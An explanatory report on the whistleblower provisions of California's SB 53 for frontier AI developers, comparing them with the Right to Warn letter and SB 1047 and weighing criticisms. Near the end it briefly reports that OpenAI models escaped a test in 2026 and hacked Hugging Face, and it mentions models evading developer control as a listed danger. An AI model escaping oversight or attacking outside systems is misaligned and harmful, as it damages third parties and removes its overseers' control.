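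Nobody discussed these cuts at the 11 September hearing. According to the CalMatters transcript, Wiener went through the main amendments and mentioned the whistleblower protections only to point out that they applied to smaller models too. Adam Billen of Encode said the amendments resulted from negotiations with the Governor's administration and stakeholders. The trade associations' witnesses referred members to their letter.

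Bauer-Kahan explained this time why whistleblowers needed more protection, which she had not done at the 2024 hearing. The committee's vice-chair, Diane Dixon, asked whether "nefarious" people would care about obeying the law. Bauer-Kahan replied that such people would not identify themselves, but that the "good actors" inside AI companies could come forward if the law protected them. She added that the working group's report supported this part of the bill. Again, no one mentioned the Right to Warn letter or the exit agreements. The committee passed the bill 12–1, the Legislature approved it within days, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

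### The whistleblower chapter as enacted

The whistleblower provisions are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, separate from the transparency rules. They apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, but only large frontier developers have to set up an internal reporting channel.

A frontier developer may not make or enforce a rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected disclosure, and it may not retaliate against an employee who makes one. Because the ban includes enforcement, it also applies to contracts signed before the law existed. The developer may still use nondisclosure and nondisparagement agreements, as long as they do not prevent these disclosures or those that section 1102.5 protects.

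The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated the transparency rules. Since large developers must follow the safety frameworks they publish, skipping a promised safety test can now be a violation. Protection for the engineer in the earlier example, whose managers cut testing short to meet a launch date, would depend largely on what the company had promised in its framework.

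Covered employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline must keep a caller's identity confidential during the initial review. California's Office of Emergency Services is not one of the listed recipients, although SB 53 has it receive reports of critical safety incidents from developers and the public. This chapter therefore protects an employee who warns the attorney general about a danger that breaks no law, but not one who warns only the Office of Emergency Services.

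Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights. They can either display a notice in every workplace and give equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or give each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and have them acknowledge it.

The internal channel must let covered employees report anonymously. An employee need only believe "in good faith" that the information shows a danger or a violation, which is an easier standard to meet than the one for reports to the authorities. As SB 1047 would have required, the company must send the employee monthly updates and share the reports and responses at least once a quarter with officers and directors whom the employee has not accused of wrongdoing.

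In court, the employee must first show that the protected report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. For example, a developer that fired an employee a week after a report to the attorney general would need strong evidence that it had already planned the firing. California applies the same rule to claims under section 1102.5.

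The employee can also ask for an injunction, a court order that could block or reverse a dismissal while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the company's conduct would deter other employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company may still discipline or dismiss the employee for unrelated conduct. The court may award reasonable attorney's fees to an employee who wins. These rules on proof, injunctions and fees had been in the bill since April, and the September cuts did not change them.

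From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must submit an annual report to the Legislature and the Governor on the disclosures received from covered employees and reviewed. The law does not require the attorney general to "publish" a summary, although staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used that word in their comments. The report will contain only anonymised, combined information and must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The attorney general may pass individual disclosures to other parts of government, but they are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so journalists cannot use that law to obtain them.

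## The law in force, compared with what the letter asked for

The Right to Warn letter asked that employees be able to warn the public about dangers if other routes failed. SB 53 protects a warning only if it goes to a government authority or to someone inside the company who can act on it. Largely because of this difference, the law meets none of the letter's four principles in full.

### The four principles

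SB 53 partly meets the letter's first principle, that companies should not prohibit criticism over risk or punish it by interfering with vested equity. A developer may not use a contract to stop a covered employee from warning the attorney general, or retaliate afterwards. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not list forms of retaliation, but cancelling an employee's equity because of such a warning would clearly be one. But SB 53 does not stop a company from making departing employees promise never to criticise it in the press, or from taking back their equity if they break that promise.

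The new chapter mentions equity once, in a sentence saying that a loss in its value does not count as damage to property. Under the chapter, a catastrophic risk can involve more than $1 billion in property damage, and the sentence seems to stop anyone from counting a fall in share prices towards that amount. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* instead takes the sentence to mean that whistleblowers could not sue over a fall in the value of their shares. The sentence neither allows nor forbids a company to take back an employee's equity.

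The second principle called for a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. SB 53 partly meets this too. Large developers must have an anonymous internal channel, and their directors must see the reports. Employees can also call the attorney general's hotline. But the law does not provide for an independent organisation, and employees have no way to check that the internal channel is anonymous. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that companies may try to find out who sent a report, which is easier when only a small group of covered employees can use the channel.

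The institute also found that an employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but needs "reasonable cause to believe" to have a retaliation claim under the new chapter. An employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel as intended, lose their anonymity and then have no claim under SB 53 if the company fired them.

The letter's third principle would let employees raise concerns with the public, independent experts, the board and regulators. SB 53 covers only concerns raised with the board and regulators. It would not have protected the three researchers OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 for going to an outside safety organisation, even if they had been warning about a catastrophic risk.

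SB 53, however, gives employees more freedom to disclose trade secrets than the letter's third principle, which let companies protect such secrets. Section 1102.5 has an exception for trade secrets, but the new chapter does not, so a covered employee can apparently give the attorney general a test result that contains them. The attorney general must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets before passing a report to another part of government.

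SB 53 meets no part of the fourth principle, on publishing confidential information as a last resort. The institute notes that the law does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent.

The signatories also wanted these freedoms for former employees. SB 53 defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for" certain work and does not mention former employees, so it may not protect reports they make after leaving.

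### A model released without approval

Daniel Kokotajlo alleges that in 2022 Microsoft tested a new OpenAI model in India without the required approval from the two companies' joint safety board. An OpenAI engineer who learned of a test like this might want to tell the attorney general.

Section 1102.5 alone would probably not help, because the board's approval was a company requirement and not a legal one.

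SB 1047 as passed would have given the engineer a better case. Developers would have had to follow their own safety protocols, so if the protocol required the board's approval, the engineer could have reported a violation to the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner. If the protocol did not require it, the engineer would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have been hard to show for a small trial of a chatbot.

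SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a frontier model. If the published framework requires a board's approval, releasing the model without that approval is a violation with a penalty of up to $1 million, and any employee can report it to a government agency under section 1102.5. If only an internal policy requires the approval, releasing the model without it breaks no law.

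The company could also argue that a limited trial was not deployment, because SB 53's definition excludes giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate a model. If a partner had run the trial, the engineer might also have to show that OpenAI itself had violated the framework, because the new chapter covers violations by "the frontier developer".

Neither bill would have covered the events of 2022, even if it had been in force then. Both apply only to companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations or, under SB 53, have begun to train one. The Assembly staff estimated that no company had done so even by 2024. The engineer's only protection in 2022 would have come from section 1102.5.

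### A departing employee with something to report

Suppose a safety researcher is about to leave a large AI company and has signed a nondisparagement agreement. The researcher has good reason to think a model could help someone make a biological weapon that would kill thousands of people. The company has broken no law. The researcher wants to warn the attorney general and, if nothing happens, a newspaper.

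While still employed, the researcher can safely report the danger to the attorney general. The researcher is a covered employee because their job is to assess this sort of danger, and the company may not enforce a contract that would prevent the report. Waiting until after leaving the company would be much riskier, because a court would then have to decide whether "employee" includes former employees.

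The attorney general may not be able to do much with a report. The institute notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken the law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 has no provision for publishing complaints, although the attorney general may pass the report to other parts of government.

If the researcher then goes to the newspaper, SB 53 gives no protection, and the company can try to enforce the agreement. Another California law, section 12964.5 of the Government Code, limits nondisparagement agreements that would stop employees from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. That section might help if the company had broken its published safety framework, but not if the researcher was reporting a danger that broke no law. Under the letter's fourth principle, the company would have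 promised not to retaliate, provided that the other processes really had failed.

### Which companies the law covers

The whistleblower chapter applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have started training a single model using more than 10^26 operations. Companies rarely publish how many operations they use. According to the institute, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026, and only OpenAI was known to be a large frontier developer.

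Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed on 4 December that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53 counts later stages of training, such as fine-tuning, as well as the original run. Anthropic's figure also includes them, according to a clarification by its co-founder Sam McCandlish that backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

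"Most" allows for exceptions, and Anthropic is a frontier developer if even one Claude model has crossed the threshold, or if the company has begun training one that will. A commenter on the LessWrong post guessed that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, had crossed it. That is plausible, but Anthropic has not said so.

A covered employee at a frontier developer can report a catastrophic risk from any of the company's foundation models (general-purpose AI models), even those trained with little computing. An employee of a company that trains only smaller models has no rights under the chapter, however dangerous those models are. Wiener's remark at the September 2025 hearing that the protections applied to smaller models was therefore right only for companies that also have a large one.

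The transparency rules are narrower, which weakens the protection for employees outside the safety team. A company's safety framework must cover only its frontier models. If Anthropic broke a promise about a Claude model below the threshold, it might not violate SB 53, and these employees would then have no violation to report under section 1102.5. Anthropic says most of the models it released in 2026 were below the threshold.

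McCandlish said that Anthropic had called the threshold of 10^26 FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that it had recommended 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

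### Criticisms and replies

SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk", and a risk exists before anyone is hurt. The San Francisco Public Press was therefore too harsh in saying that the law mostly protects employees only after someone has been hurt. It reasoned that three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" involve actual harm, but that definition determines which employees the law covers, not what they may report. When the Public Press asked Wiener whether the law protected reports made before any harm, he sounded uncertain but gave an answer that the text supports, saying, "I think it would be before or after".

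The definition of "covered employee" is a more serious problem because, as the institute shows, it can reasonably be read in two very different ways. The law covers employees responsible for addressing the risk of a critical safety incident, and one kind of incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to loss of property. On a broad reading, the law therefore covers anyone who works on information security, while on a narrow reading it covers only the safety staff who work on catastrophic risks. The institute thinks the broad wording probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court may have to decide, and an employee has to choose whether to speak up without knowing how it will rule.

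Employees who do not qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections can still use section 1102.5 to report violations of the law's rules. Any employee can now tell the attorney general that a large developer has ignored its safety framework, misled the public about following it or failed to report a critical safety incident. The institute considers this the law's major success.

Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that SB 53 leaves out contractors, consultants and external auditors, many of whom are highly qualified to spot a problem. Section 1102.5 does not fill this gap for contractors, because it does not cover them either. The institute suggests that some contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts could persuade a court that they are really employees, but few people would want to risk their income on that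 argument.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, defended the narrower protections to the Public Press. He said that if too many people qualified, more of them might use the law unfairly against companies, and that the sponsors took companies' worries about trade secrets seriously. The worry about trade secrets is reasonable, and it is a good reason not to protect reports to newspapers. It is a much weaker reason to exclude contractors, because SB 53 already deals with much of the problem by limiting who can receive a report. A contractor who shows a test result to the attorney general helps competitors no more than an employee who does the same.

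Luskin and the institute have both criticized the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Read literally, the law does not protect an employee who warns the attorney general about a danger that breaks no law but would kill 49 people. The harm must also come from a single incident, so a warning about a model that seemed likely to kill hundreds of people separately, over several months, might not be protected. New York's general whistleblower law, which the state is relying on for AI companies too, has no such threshold. It protects employees who reasonably believe that something poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety".

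Employees need reasonable cause to believe that 51 people would die, not proof, and they are still protected if they turn out to be wrong. The institute calls this standard friendly to whistleblowers. Reporting a violation of SB 53's rules requires no minimum number of casualties. Even so, it is very hard to estimate how many people a new technology might kill, so a cautious employee might reasonably decide to say nothing.

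The institute also calls the penalty for retaliation meagre. SB 53 left the maximum at $10,000, while a large developer that breaks the transparency rules can be penalized up to $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum for a large developer, takes in $10,000 about every eleven minutes. SB 1047 would have used the same $10,000 figure but would also have let the attorney general seek damages, including punitive damages.

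A lawsuit by the employee could cost the company far more than the penalty. The institute expects a whistleblower who sued could win damages as well as a court order against the company. Luskin is less confident, because the new chapter does not specify back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and she expects long disputes over which of these a court can award. SB 53 also lets companies require arbitration, so they could keep some cases out of open court. Private lawsuits probably deter companies more than the penalty does, but nobody will know by how much until an employee brings a case.

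Luskin and the institute both complain that employees who go to the authorities have no guarantee of confidentiality. This is partly wrong, because the attorney general's hotline has a confidentiality rule. They have a better point about members of Congress, who may not count as a "federal authority" under SB 53. Luskin also asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one, but this hardly matters, because the federal attorney general qualifies as a federal authority either way.

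### The first year

No complaint or lawsuit under the new chapter was publicly known by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about how well the law works, because internal reports and hotline calls are confidential, and a company that settles a dispute early has good reason to keep it quiet. The attorney general's first annual report, due from January 2027, should at least show whether employees are using the law.

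The biggest test of SB 53 so far concerned the companies' own duty to report incidents. In 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). McCandlish attributed the gap to relying on the 10^26 threshold alone.

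The law might still have protected a covered employee who reported the hack. Its whistleblower chapter applies to models of any size, and its list of dangers includes models that evade their developer's control. But the employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the escape revealed a specific danger of much greater harm, above the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update SB 53, but after the hack he said that Newsom should have gone with the original bill, SB 1047. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, had asked California to strengthen it.

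California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Lowering the threshold in those definitions would give whistleblower rights to employees at more companies, but the department cannot make that change itself. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to update its threshold by regulation every year.

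The federal government could weaken the law or make it less important. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations. SB 53 gives way to federal law where the two conflict, but an executive order is not a statute, so the administration would have to win in court or persuade Congress to act. If a court struck down only the transparency rules, the whistleblower chapter could survive, because SB 53's provisions are severable. Employees could still report catastrophic risks, but they would lose the part of the law that helps the most people, the right to report violations of the transparency rules.

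Senator Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in May 2025, would do more for whistleblowers than SB 53 does. According to Luskin, it covers current and former employees as well as independent contractors, sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage, and requires only good faith. It also provides full remedies and voids arbitration agreements. If Congress passed it, a former employee in Kokotajlo's position would no longer depend on how a California court reads "employee".
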